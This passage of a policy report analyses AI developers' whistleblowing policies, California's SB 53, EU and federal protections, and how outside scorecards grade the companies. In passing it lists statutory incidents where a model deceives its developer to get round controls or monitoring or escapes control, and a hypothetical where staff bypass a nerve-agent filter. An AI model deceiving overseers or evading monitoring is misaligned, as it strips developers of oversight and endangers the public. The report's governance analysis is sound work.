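Meta also described a new procedure that it was still developing. Staff would be able to report, anonymously if they chose, any breach of the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework or any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The quoted phrase also appears in SB 53. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These people would understand a report about a skipped test, which many compliance departments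 would not. But if the Chief AI Officer has a say in releases, the procedure would repeat the weakness of Anthropic's first policy, under which reports went by default to an executive who had approved the release.

xAI answered twice in 2025, and the two sets of answers could almost describe different companies. The Future of Life Institute published the first in July.

| | July 2025 | Winter 2025 |
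|---|---|---|
| Starting an investigation | Needs management's approval | Needs no approval, even for senior management |
| Anonymous reports | Not accepted | Accepted, with no technical protection specified |
| What staff can report | Violations of law, safety concerns that break no policy, pressure to compromise safety, misleading statements about AI | Violations of law |
| Protected reports to outsiders | Only if there is an imminent risk of serious harm or a reasonable fear of physical harm | Reports to a regulator |
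| Forms of retaliation named | Five, including dismissal and blacklisting | None |
| Deadlines | None | None |

xAI may have rewritten its policy in the second half of 2025, or two people may have read the same policy differently. The later answers are better on independence and anonymity but much worse on scope. In July, Ines could have reported the skipped test as a safety concern, but by winter she would have needed to show that it broke a law. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, and SpaceX bought the company in February of that year, so even the later answers may be out of date.

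### The reasons for not publishing

Few companies have explained why they don't publish their whistleblowing policies in full. The only reason xAI gave in July 2025 was that its policy applies just to employees, and in the winter survey it left the space for a reason blank. The July reason would justify keeping almost any workplace policy private, and it doesn't account for people deciding whether to work there.

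According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta had given no public reason for not publishing its full whistleblowing policy as of the Winter 2025 index. In 2026 the company wrote that the policy is available to all its personnel and that the code of conduct summarises it for everyone else. This explains why Meta thinks publication is unnecessary, but not what harm it would do. Meta is unlikely to regard the policy as very secret, since its entire workforce already has access to it.

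Google says it already has a public whistleblowing policy, so it has given no reason for withholding its internal ones. When the survey asked whether the policy was publicly accessible, Google chose "public", linked to its code of conduct and added that "several internal policies" cover whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute disagreed and recorded that Google DeepMind has no public policy.

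### Whether a code of conduct is enough

Google hasn't defended its position at length, but there is a reasonable case for it. A code of conduct is a real commitment, and the document staff are most likely to have read. It can also be broader than a specialised policy. Anthropic gets credit for publishing a policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but its rules on every other kind of wrongdoing remain private, so it also falls short if the standard is that outsiders can see every relevant rule.

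Critics reply that a code leaves out the parts worth checking. The Future of Life Institute treats a code as only part of a policy and warns that private policies "can hide restrictive terms". AIWI likewise rates Google DeepMind at only Level 0.

The two published policies support the critics' case. The main weakness in OpenAI's policy is that an unintended breach of its safety framework probably goes to a track with no deadlines and no formal investigation. The main weakness in Anthropic's is a definition that may protect only what the law already protects. Both weaknesses are in the detailed wording, which a summary in a code of conduct would have left out. Google's internal policies may have no comparable weaknesses, or they may have worse ones. A code of conduct can tell employees where to report a concern, but they need the full policy to judge whether reporting is safe.

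### Google in the Dutch comparison

*Whistleblowing Frameworks 2024* (Sen, de Groot et al., 2024), produced for the Dutch chapter of Transparency International, used public information to compare the whistleblowing arrangements of 70 companies operating in the Netherlands, including Google. AIWI reports that Google finished in the bottom three and cites the result as evidence that companies' internal policies differ starkly in quality.

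The method makes that reading doubtful. The researchers sent each company a questionnaire worth up to 27 points: 5 for protecting reporters, 12 for the procedure and 10 for workplace culture. Only 29 companies filled it in, so the researchers used public documents to answer for the other 41, including Google. The only document they list for Google is its code of conduct.

Companies that answered averaged 73 per cent, compared with 53 for those that did not. The gap was widest on culture, at 61 against 37 per cent, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a company surveys its staff or shares lessons from past cases. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that desk research "inevitably leads to a lower score", but add that companies with weak systems may also be less willing to take part. They ranked both groups together anyway, hoping that a low ranking would encourage companies to improve and to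 answer next time. They also caution that the scores measure protection only on paper.

Google's ranking is therefore poor evidence about its internal policies, though it is better evidence about its disclosure. Google was in the bottom three of all 70 companies, so it was also in the bottom three of the 41 that didn't answer the questionnaire, all of which the researchers scored in the same way. It had published less that earned points than nearly every other company in that group. A year later, Google's own survey answers described the best policy in the AI industry, but no outsider had read its internal policies on either occasion.

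No later ranking covers Google. *Whistleblowing Frameworks 2026* (Schoen, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2026) assessed Dutch public authorities instead of companies. It offers some support for AIWI's argument that outside criticism leads to better policies. The authorities were allowed to make changes during the research, and most improved their reporting rules in response to the recommendations. This finding may not apply to Google, however, because the authorities were public bodies dealing with a cooperative assessor, and Google did not return the questionnaire.

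### Trillium's proposal to Alphabet's shareholders

Trillium Asset Management, an American investment firm that held about $150 million of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, put a proposal on whistleblowing to shareholders in 2020 and again in 2021. The proposal, set out in Trillium's *Alphabet* (2021), urged the board to oversee an independent review of how effectively Alphabet's whistleblower policies protected human rights, and to publish a report on the company's website. Trillium was asking for evidence of whether the policies worked, which is closer to AIWI's Level 2 than to publishing the policies themselves.

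The 2021 proposal drew on events at Google over a few months. According to Trillium, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, in December 2020. That month the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, alleged that Google had illegally fired and surveilled employees who were organising. Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had violated its security policies.

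Alphabet asked shareholders to vote against the proposal. According to Global Sustain's *TRILLIUM* (2021), a repost of a Forbes article, Alphabet said that its policies strictly prohibited retaliation and that since September 2020 it had improved its investigations process, without specifying how, and begun analysing data from investigations. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, had opposed the 2020 proposal, arguing that Alphabet's policy was in line with those of Amazon and Facebook. Jonas Kron of Trillium replied that, whether or not Google had a policy, "it doesn't seem to be working", and that the company needed a third-party audit.

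Kron made the stronger argument. Trillium complained about Alphabet's practices, and Alphabet responded mainly by pointing to its rules. A comparison with Amazon and Facebook shows only that the policy was normal for the industry.

The proposal won about 5 per cent of the vote in 2020. PRI's *Report on Whistleblower Policies and Practices*, an entry in a database kept by the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, records 10.38 per cent for 2021. No proposal can pass without the support of Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who control a majority of the votes through a special class of shares. A later Trillium proposal to Alphabet, on climate, won 8.2 per cent of all votes but 21.6 per cent of those cast by independent shareholders, according to *Alphabet Inc* (2024), a page from the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow. If the ratio was similar in 2021, roughly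 a quarter of the independent vote supported the whistleblowing review.

### Meta's non-disparagement case

Meta's private policy scored 4.7 out of 10 for quality in the Summer 2026 index, not far behind OpenAI's published one at 5.4. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's scores reasonable, but said the company weakened them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

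Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), signed the agreement when she left and later wrote a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta went to arbitration, claiming that she had broken the agreement, and obtained an emergency ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. Each breach could cost her $50,000. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, accused Meta of trying to "silence and punish" her. In 2026 Wynn-Williams's lawyer said that he was not allowed to promote the book either.

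According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's defence is that she signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it. This may well be right under contract law. A memoir is also very different from a report to the Integrity Line, and the case doesn't show that Meta would punish an engineer who reported a skipped test internally.

The criticism is still fair, because an internal channel is only part of what protects a whistleblower. Someone whose report has no effect may resign and want to warn the public, and at that point the exit agreement matters more than the whistleblowing policy. OpenAI dropped most of its non-disparagement clauses after the backlash in 2024, while Meta has gone to arbitration to enforce one. According to the index, the National Labor Relations Board had earlier ruled some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegally broad.

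One question in the 2026 survey was whether a company's agreements contain clauses that could deter current or former employees from disclosing AI safety concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic answered it, and Google had answered it in the previous survey, but Meta appears to have left it blank.

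## California's SB 53: a reporting channel required by law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to give their safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting certain dangers internally, but it doesn't require them to publish the channel's rules.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In late January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That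 list is probably out of date. SpaceX bought xAI the next month, and because the law includes affiliates' revenue, xAI has very likely passed the $500 million threshold. Anthropic was not on the list but had already published a framework for complying with the law.

### What the law requires

| Requirement | Who must meet it | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation against covered employees, and no contract or policy that stops them reporting | All frontier developers | Nothing |
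| Notice of rights, either on permanent display at work or in writing every year | All frontier developers | Nothing |
| An anonymous internal process | Large frontier developers | Nothing |
| Monthly updates to the person who reported | Large frontier developers | Nothing |
| Quarterly sharing of reports and responses with officers and directors | Large frontier developers | Nothing |
| A safety framework that the company must follow | Large frontier developers | The text, with any redactions |

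The monthly update must cover the status of the investigation and what the company has done in response. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises this much for a safety concern in its published policy. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share the report with that officer or director.

The law requires only a "reasonable" process and gives little guidance on who should run the channel. LawAI worries that people would be deterred from using a channel run by the company's lawyers or by an executive whom a report might accuse. The law also does not forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report, and the company has fewer people to suspect if it opens the channel only to the staff the law covers.

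An employee who sues over retaliation has fairly strong legal tools. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. She can also seek her lawyers' fees and an injunction, which stays in force during an appeal. But *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that the text doesn't spell out back pay or damages and leaves arbitration agreements in place. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, compared with $1 million for a large developer that breaks its own framework.

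### Whom and what the law covers

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes injury, death or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes injury or death;
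- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

LawAI thinks the definition of a covered employee could cover anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risk. The courts may have to decide. OpenAI does not restrict who may use its anonymous channel for SB 53 concerns, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company treats all its employees as covered.

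A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee may also report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, even if the breach poses no danger. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

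The law sets a lower standard for using the internal channel than for protection from retaliation. Good faith is enough to file a report, but a retaliation claim requires "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger or breach. An employee who reports an honest hunch may therefore have used the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies her and demotes her.

### Two employees, one test result

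Suppose Norwell is a large frontier developer in California. Ines now runs its tests for dangerous capabilities, and Tomas works on the billing system. Both read on an internal page that a model due for release next week gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent with a little extra prompting. Norwell has added a filter, but Ines and Tomas each get past it in an afternoon. Under the company's framework, its leadership may accept such a risk, and the company's public statements are accurate.

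Ines is a covered employee on almost any reading of SB 53. She can use the anonymous channel or go to her manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority. The law protects her if she reasonably believes that the release could lead to more than 50 deaths, even if she doesn't identify a broken law.

SB 53 doesn't protect Tomas, and Norwell doesn't have to let him use the anonymous channel. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, covers him only if he reports a violation of law, and he can't point to one. Although he knows what Ines knows, his protection depends on Norwell's own policy.

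Suppose instead that the framework requires Norwell to repeat the tests after adding a filter, and Norwell skips them. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so skipping the tests breaks state law. Section 1102.5 then protects Tomas if he reports the violation to the Attorney General or a superior. A contractor who tests models for Norwell would probably have no protection in either case, because both statutes cover only employees.

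California has made it illegal for developers to break some of their promises, which helps staff far beyond the safety team. The law also gives developers the incentive Bullock and Arnold warned about, to keep their frameworks vague. Its usefulness to staff also depends on which document counts as the framework. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a document separate from its RSP, so the law may not help someone in Tomas's position if only the RSP was breached.

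### What outsiders will be able to read

SB 53 does not require companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. The framework they must publish has to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company follows it, and a company could describe its reporting channel there. But the company would then risk a penalty if it didn't run the channel as described, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave the description out.

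Beginning on 1 January 2027, the state Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The statute doesn't expressly require publication, but it exempts only the employees' own reports from California's public records law, so the public should be able to obtain the annual report.

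Even a total number of reports would be new, because none of AIWI's six target companies has published one. However, the Attorney General will count only reports made to the state, not those that stay inside a company. The wording also seems to leave out people like Tomas who rely on section 1102.5. The law doesn't ask for a breakdown by company, and the Attorney General must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or a reporter's confidentiality. If only a handful of people report, these omissions may leave little to publish. A low total would also be hard to interpret, because someone whose company fixed the problem has no need to go to the state.

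Outsiders would learn more if companies released totals from the quarterly reports to directors. The law now ensures that large frontier developers have at least the basic figures for AIWI's Level 2.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced that list with the present definition. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

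Some early supporters were unhappy with the result. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that the law covered only certain people in certain parts of a company, and only certain threats. The experts Newsom convened to advise on AI policy had recommended protecting contractors as well as employees. LawAI finds the casualty threshold unprecedented. A risk of 49 deaths would not meet it, while New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

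The Public Press goes too far, though, in concluding that most protection begins only after someone has been hurt. It treats the four critical safety incidents as a list of what staff may report, but the statute uses them to define which staff it covers. Ines may report a foreseeable danger or a breach of the transparency rules even if no one has been injured. Rosenberg says a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute requires only reasonable cause, not proof, but estimating a death toll is still daunting for someone deciding whether to risk her job.

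Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, calls it "a very bold new step" because it protects people who report unsafe practices that may not be illegal. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill and later backed AIWI's campaign, says it was meant to strike a balance, because protecting more people could lead to more unfair use of the law and companies feared for their trade secrets. LawAI sees another advantage in the narrow definition of who is protected, since safety staff are best placed to judge a risk and their reports should therefore be better informed.

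Wiener's claim is fair as a comparison with section 1102.5, but the Public Press points out that laws on aviation, railways and Californian health care already protected such reports. The argument about trade secrets seems weaker to me. SB 53 protects reports to managers and government, not to journalists, and exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Those limits would have protected secrets just as well if the law had covered Tomas. Letting more people report would give the government more secrets, but the Attorney General must already weigh that risk before passing a report on.

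It is unclear who asked for the changes. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that Wiener's office said they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but would not give names. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded broad support for the bill, including Anthropic's, but warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the amendments. The list of supporters is therefore poor evidence that they approved of the narrower protection.

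### What the EU adds

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It has no casualty threshold and also covers contractors and suppliers. If Norwell's skipped test breached the AI Act, the Directive could protect Ines, Tomas and the contractor. It would protect Ines less if Norwell had broken no rule, which is the situation where SB 53 helps her most.

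The protection has practical limits. AIWI tells insiders that it is for people whose contracts fall under EU law, and artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be late in applying it. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that lawmakers have also postponed parts of the AI Act itself through the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, so the postponed duties can't be breached yet.

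The European Commission's AI Office runs a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate complaint tool that any person or organisation can use. These tools give a regulator more to check, but neither the Directive nor the AI Act requires a company to publish its internal policy.

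### Federal law and the pending bill

American securities law can leave employees less protected from retaliation if they report only through an internal channel. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. In *Digital Realty*, a 2018 ruling that AIWI warns insiders about, the Supreme Court applied that definition to the Act's ban on retaliation.

Suppose Ines discovers that Norwell told investors it had finished tests that it had skipped. She tells Compliance on Monday, and Norwell dismisses her on Friday. She has no claim under Dodd-Frank, even if everything she said was true. She could have had one if she had also written to the SEC before Friday. The ruling does not affect SB 53 or section 1102.5, which both protect internal reports. Outsiders can check whether a company's published policy tells staff about this risk. OpenAI's policy does not mention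 it.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports made internally or to government about "substantial and specific" dangers from AI, and about security flaws that could let someone steal a model. It would also make any contract that waives these rights unenforceable. But Bullock and Arnold note that it imposes no affirmative duties. Companies would not have to set up a reporting channel, update anyone or publish anything, so the bill would make reporting safer but would not make internal policies easier to check.

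Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and 22 groups have since urged the responsible Senate committee to support it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). That month, according to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but covered contractors too. By mid-October, the full House had passed the defence bill, but only a committee had passed it in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 17 November, Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the defence bill (2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

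Congress could also weaken SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms, so if such a draft passed and covered the whistleblower provisions, California could lose both the required reporting channel and the Attorney General's annual figures.

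## How AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index score the policies

Two outside projects have scored AI companies on safety, including their whistleblowing policies. Their scores let readers compare companies, while a law such as SB 53 only sets a minimum for a company's internal channel. One person maintained the AI Lab Watch scorecard until September 2025. The Future of Life Institute still runs the AI Safety Index, which scores whistleblowing policies in far more detail.

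### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch began on 30 April 2024 as a one-person project with no funding. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that he had collected actions leading AI companies could take to improve safety, then evaluated the companies on them.

Stein-Perlman also sent the companies questions about matters their public documents left unclear. In *Questions for labs*, he asked several of them whether staff had a process to follow if they had concerns about safety or about how the company assessed risks, and he asked for a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI had announced a whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, so he asked it for details of its whistleblower policy, months before OpenAI published it.

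Stein-Perlman got few answers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic sent corrections and clarified a couple of the company's policies, and in response Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's overall score from 45 to 48. Most of his questions to Anthropic went unanswered, and no other company had sent substantive corrections.

Stein-Perlman wanted objective criteria that he could apply using public information, which limited what he could score. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he agreed with a reader that Google probably had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic, but he couldn't find a public criterion that would show it. Whistleblowing poses the same difficulty, since outsiders can see whether a published policy names a hotline but can rarely check how managers treat a colleague who has used it.

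In May 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) replaced the scorecard with a version that had new content throughout, which he announced in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. A copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) from that July has seven weighted categories. Risk assessment counts for 27 per cent and preventing AI systems from scheming for 21 per cent. The others are safety research, misuse, security, sharing information about risks, and planning. None is devoted to internal governance or whistleblowing. Anthropic led with 27 per cent, followed by Google DeepMind with 21 and OpenAI with 17, but readers can learn almost nothing from these scores about how each company treats a worried employee.

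Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, three months before Anthropic published its reporting policy and four months before OpenAI revised its own. The site therefore never assessed the current version of either policy.

At the launch, he had said that a scorecard meant for public attention would need a credible organisation, recognised experts and a set process behind it, and that he expected someone else to provide one soon. The AI Safety Index fits that description well.

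### Three indicators and one letter grade

The Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain, Governance and Accountability, has four indicators, and three of them concern whistleblowing. (The fourth asks whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit.)

**Policy transparency** records how much an outsider can read: nothing, fragments or the full policy. For full policies, the Future of Life Institute also considers whether the text relies on internal documents that outsiders cannot see, and whether the company publishes results, such as the number of reports and how far staff trust the system. Publishing results is close to AIWI's Level 2. The grading sheets also quote relevant rules, including one from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists putting the whistleblower policy on the company's website as an example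 of a healthy risk culture. Although only an example, this is the closest thing to an official request for publication.

**Policy quality** is a score out of 10, built from 29 items.

**Reporting culture and track record** covers known retaliation cases, the use of non-disparagement agreements, leaks, resignations over safety, and what leaders say about dissent. The institute's example of best practice is a company where at least 70 per cent of staff say in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and that has had no credible retaliation case for 24 months. Recent evidence should count double, to reward reform.

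This third indicator is the most relevant to whether a channel works, but the evidence for it is uneven. For OpenAI, the 2026 sheet records that the company dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January after she opposed a planned erotica feature. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. For Google, the sheet lists an engineer who says he lost his job for protesting against military work, which Google disputes, and a sales employee in London whose whistleblowing claim a judge dismissed. Neither Google case involves a dangerous model. The sheet lists no incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and the graders disagreed about how to treat this. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of reported retaliation. A company with more employees and more press coverage will have more reported cases even if it treats whistleblowers no worse.

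Seven outside experts receive the evidence, though not all of them grade every domain. Each expert gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain, and the institute averages these grades. The institute does not set weights within a domain, so no formula determines how much the quality score affects the final grade. An expert who counted all four governance indicators equally would make policy quality a quarter of the domain grade and about 4 per cent of the company's overall grade, but another expert could ignore it.

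The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a sheet from the July 2025 edition of the index, gives a weight for every criterion. For instance, having a named owner for each key risk makes up a quarter of the decision-making score. Outsiders can recalculate those scores, but not the governance grade.

A company's governance grade is a poor guide to the quality of its whistleblowing policy, because graders appear to rely heavily on other evidence. In July 2025, Anthropic and Meta had the same quality score, 2.44, but the Future of Life Institute reported governance grades of A- for Anthropic and D- for Meta. DeepSeek, with a quality score of zero, got a D+. The graders may have been right about all three, since Anthropic had renounced non-disparagement clauses and Meta had a history of using them.

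The index is also not fully independent of the publication campaign. AIWI supported the research on policy quality, and two of the seven graders in 2026 have ties to the campaign. Stuart Russell signed AIWI's call, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which also signed it. The institute says it chose graders without conflicts of interest, and none of this is a financial conflict. But because of these ties, agreement between AIWI and the index does not amount to two separate opinions.

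### How the quality score works

The 29 items draw on ISO 37002, the ICC guidelines and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, with some additions for AI. The institute's staff score each item from 0 to 10, using public documents and the company's answers to a survey. If they have no information, they give 0.

| Group | Items | Examples | Most that one item can add to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
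| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | Who is protected; an anonymous two-way channel; a separate channel for reports about executives | 0.25 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | Confidentiality; a list of prohibited forms of retaliation; exceptions to non-disparagement agreements | 0.29 |
| Investigation | 5 | Acknowledgement within seven days; feedback within three months; a right of appeal | 0.40 |
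| System governance | 5 | Measures of effectiveness; rules on keeping and deleting data; training; outside certification | 0.40 |
| AI-specific provisions | 4 | Protection for reporting breaches of a safety framework, or deception of outside evaluators | 0.50 |

The institute averages the items in each group and then takes the plain mean of the five group averages. OpenAI's group averages in July 2025 were 6.3, 4, 2.2, 1 and 4.3, so its overall score was:

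(6.3 + 4 + 2.2 + 1 + 4.3) / 5 = 17.8 / 5 = 3.56

Every group has the same weight whatever its size, so an item in a small group counts for more. Oddly, a policy on data retention can add 0.40 to a company's score, but strict confidentiality for the reporter can add only 0.29. If Norwell could improve only one thing before the next edition, setting out how long it keeps case files would raise its score more than giving Ines a way to report an executive to the board, though Ines would probably prefer the second.

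Equal weighting is defensible because any other weights would need a justification, and there is no good evidence about which clauses protect people best. A simple average is also easy to check. But the present weights depend on how many items the institute happened to write in each group, which it could avoid by counting all 29 items equally.

The system governance group makes up a fifth of the score, and nearly every company gets zero for it. In 2026, training was the only item in the group on which any company scored, and Meta got 10 for it. None of the survey's 16 questions on whistleblowing covers measures of effectiveness, data retention, case records, training or certification, and a company may do all five without mentioning them in its policy. The zeros show that these practices are undisclosed. Adding five questions to the survey would help establish whether they exist.

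In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute also scored ISO 37002, as a "gold standard". The standard got 8.35 out of 10 because it scored only 3 for protecting disclosures to the media and 4 for appeals. The AI-specific group did not apply to it, and OpenAI averaged about 3.4 on the other four groups. Comparing a company with the standard is more useful than comparing it with a perfect 10, which even the standard did not reach, but later editions dropped the ISO column.

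### Three editions

The table gives each company's quality score, followed by its grade for the whole governance domain.

| Company | July 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44, A- | 4.7, B- | 5.7, B |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54, D | 4.9, C- | 5.6, C- |
| OpenAI | 3.56, C- | 4.8, C+ | 5.4, C |
| Meta | 2.44, D- | 2.2, D | 4.7, D+ |
| xAI | 2.32, C- | 1.0, D | 1.0, F |
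| Alibaba | Not covered | 0.5, D+ | 0.5, D- |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | 0.5, F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0, D+ | 0, D | 0, F |
| DeepSeek | 0, D+ | 0, D | 0, F |

Most of the improvement in Google's and Anthropic's scores in the second half of 2025 probably came from the survey rather than from changes to their policies. Fortune (2025) reported that the graders had survey responses from five of the eight companies for the Winter edition. The five were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Z.ai, but Z.ai declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing.

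Google's item scores are good evidence for this explanation. Fifteen rose between July and the Winter edition, and none fell. All fifteen concern subjects that the survey asks about, such as who is protected and what staff may report. The group score for the AI-specific items went from 0.5 to 9, which accounts for 1.7 of Google's 3.4-point gain. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces the survey answers, in which Google ticked every kind of concern on the list. Google's code of conduct could not have supported those scores, and in the 2026 edition the institute names only the survey as the source for Google's scores.

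Anthropic's scores changed in much the same way. They rose on fourteen items, all on subjects in the survey, while its policy was still private. The company wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) that it expected to "share more publicly in the near future", which it did in December.

Changes in Meta's and xAI's scores closely followed their survey answers. Meta did not answer the Winter survey and scored 2.2. In 2026 it answered and scored 4.7, although it still had not published its whistleblowing policy. The AI-specific group, where Meta had previously scored zero, accounted for 1.5 points of the gain. xAI's AI-specific score fell from 6 to 0 after it gave narrower answers in the winter about what staff could report. None of these changes shows that an employee's position had changed.

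OpenAI's rise from 3.56 to 4.8 is the most informative change in score, because the same three-page policy was in force throughout. The Future of Life Institute raised OpenAI's score for an outside reporting channel from 3 to 10, although OpenAI already had its Integrity Line. It also gave the policy 10 for listing prohibited forms of retaliation, although the text didn't define retaliation. OpenAI had argued in the survey that the law already treats dismissal and demotion as retaliation. That may be true, but the item measures whether the policy has a list with examples, which is partly meant to show managers who have never read a statute that moving someone off a project counts.

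A company's score can therefore rise by more than a point with no change to its published rules.

### Google in first place without a published policy

In the Winter 2025 edition, Google had the highest quality score, by only 0.1, although no outsider had read its internal policies. This result looks strange given AIWI's complaint in *Call on AI Companies* that the public is "forced to 'trust'" companies that publish nothing.

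The institute can reasonably answer that it already records Google's lack of a public policy in a separate transparency score. Giving Google zero for quality as well would penalize the company twice for the same omission. It would also give companies less reason to answer the survey, which has produced new information. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

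A problem with the scoring is that it treats published policies and survey answers differently. One item covers whether a policy protects responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed. In the Winter survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the most generous answer on outside disclosure, and each scored 10 for the item. By the next edition, Anthropic had published its reporting policy and OpenAI had published a new one. Anthropic's score for the item fell to 0 and OpenAI's to 5, while Google, which still had no published text to check, kept its 10.

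Publishing the policy raised Anthropic's accessibility score from 0 to 10, which added 0.25 to its overall score, but a lower score for media disclosure took away 0.29. Anthropic's total still rose by a point because of gains elsewhere, but a company that cared only about this score would have little reason to publish.

Google's survey answers did not always raise its score. The company claimed deadlines in the survey but scored 0 for acknowledgement within seven days and 2 for feedback within three months. Full marks on both would have added about 0.7 to its total. The scorers may have wanted to see the deadlines in writing, which would be a sensible rule, but they did not apply it to media disclosure.

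The 2026 sheet is more useful because it names the source of each company's scores. OpenAI's come from its policy and Google's from the survey. The next step would be to give two scores, one for what the public text supports and one for what the company says. A job applicant could then see from the difference how much she was taking on trust.

The graders seem to have discounted Google's quality score. In 2026 it was almost the same as Anthropic's, but they gave Google a C- for governance and Anthropic a B. The governance grade also reflects company structure and track record, so it doesn't show how much they discounted the survey answers.

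### Scores that changed without a clear reason

In July 2025, Anthropic scored 7 for measuring the effectiveness of its whistleblowing system and 8 for independent certification. In the Winter edition, both scores were 0. The score sheets include no explanation for the drop, and the survey covers neither subject.

The 7 probably reflected the promise in version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, still in force in November, to release information about noncompliance reports. The scorers may have decided that releasing some information is not the same as regularly tracking appeals, retaliation and satisfaction, which the item requires. If so, they were right to lower the 7, but 0 seems too harsh on a scale meant to measure degrees. The 8 for certification is harder to explain. It may have reflected plans for outside reviews of the RSP, but those reviews would not certify a hotline.

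The change lowered Anthropic's score by 0.6 points. Without it, the company would have scored 5.3 in the Winter edition and come first instead of third. AIWI later praised Anthropic's promise to monitor its system, yet the company again scored 0 on both items in the 2026 index.

Google's 2026 scores give a rough idea of how much the scoring varies. The company had reported no changes since the previous year, yet eleven of its 29 item scores changed. Ten rose, including the score for protecting the people who handle reports, which went from 0 to 8, and the score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0. Google's overall score rose by 0.7. Its policy may have been better than the first scorers thought.

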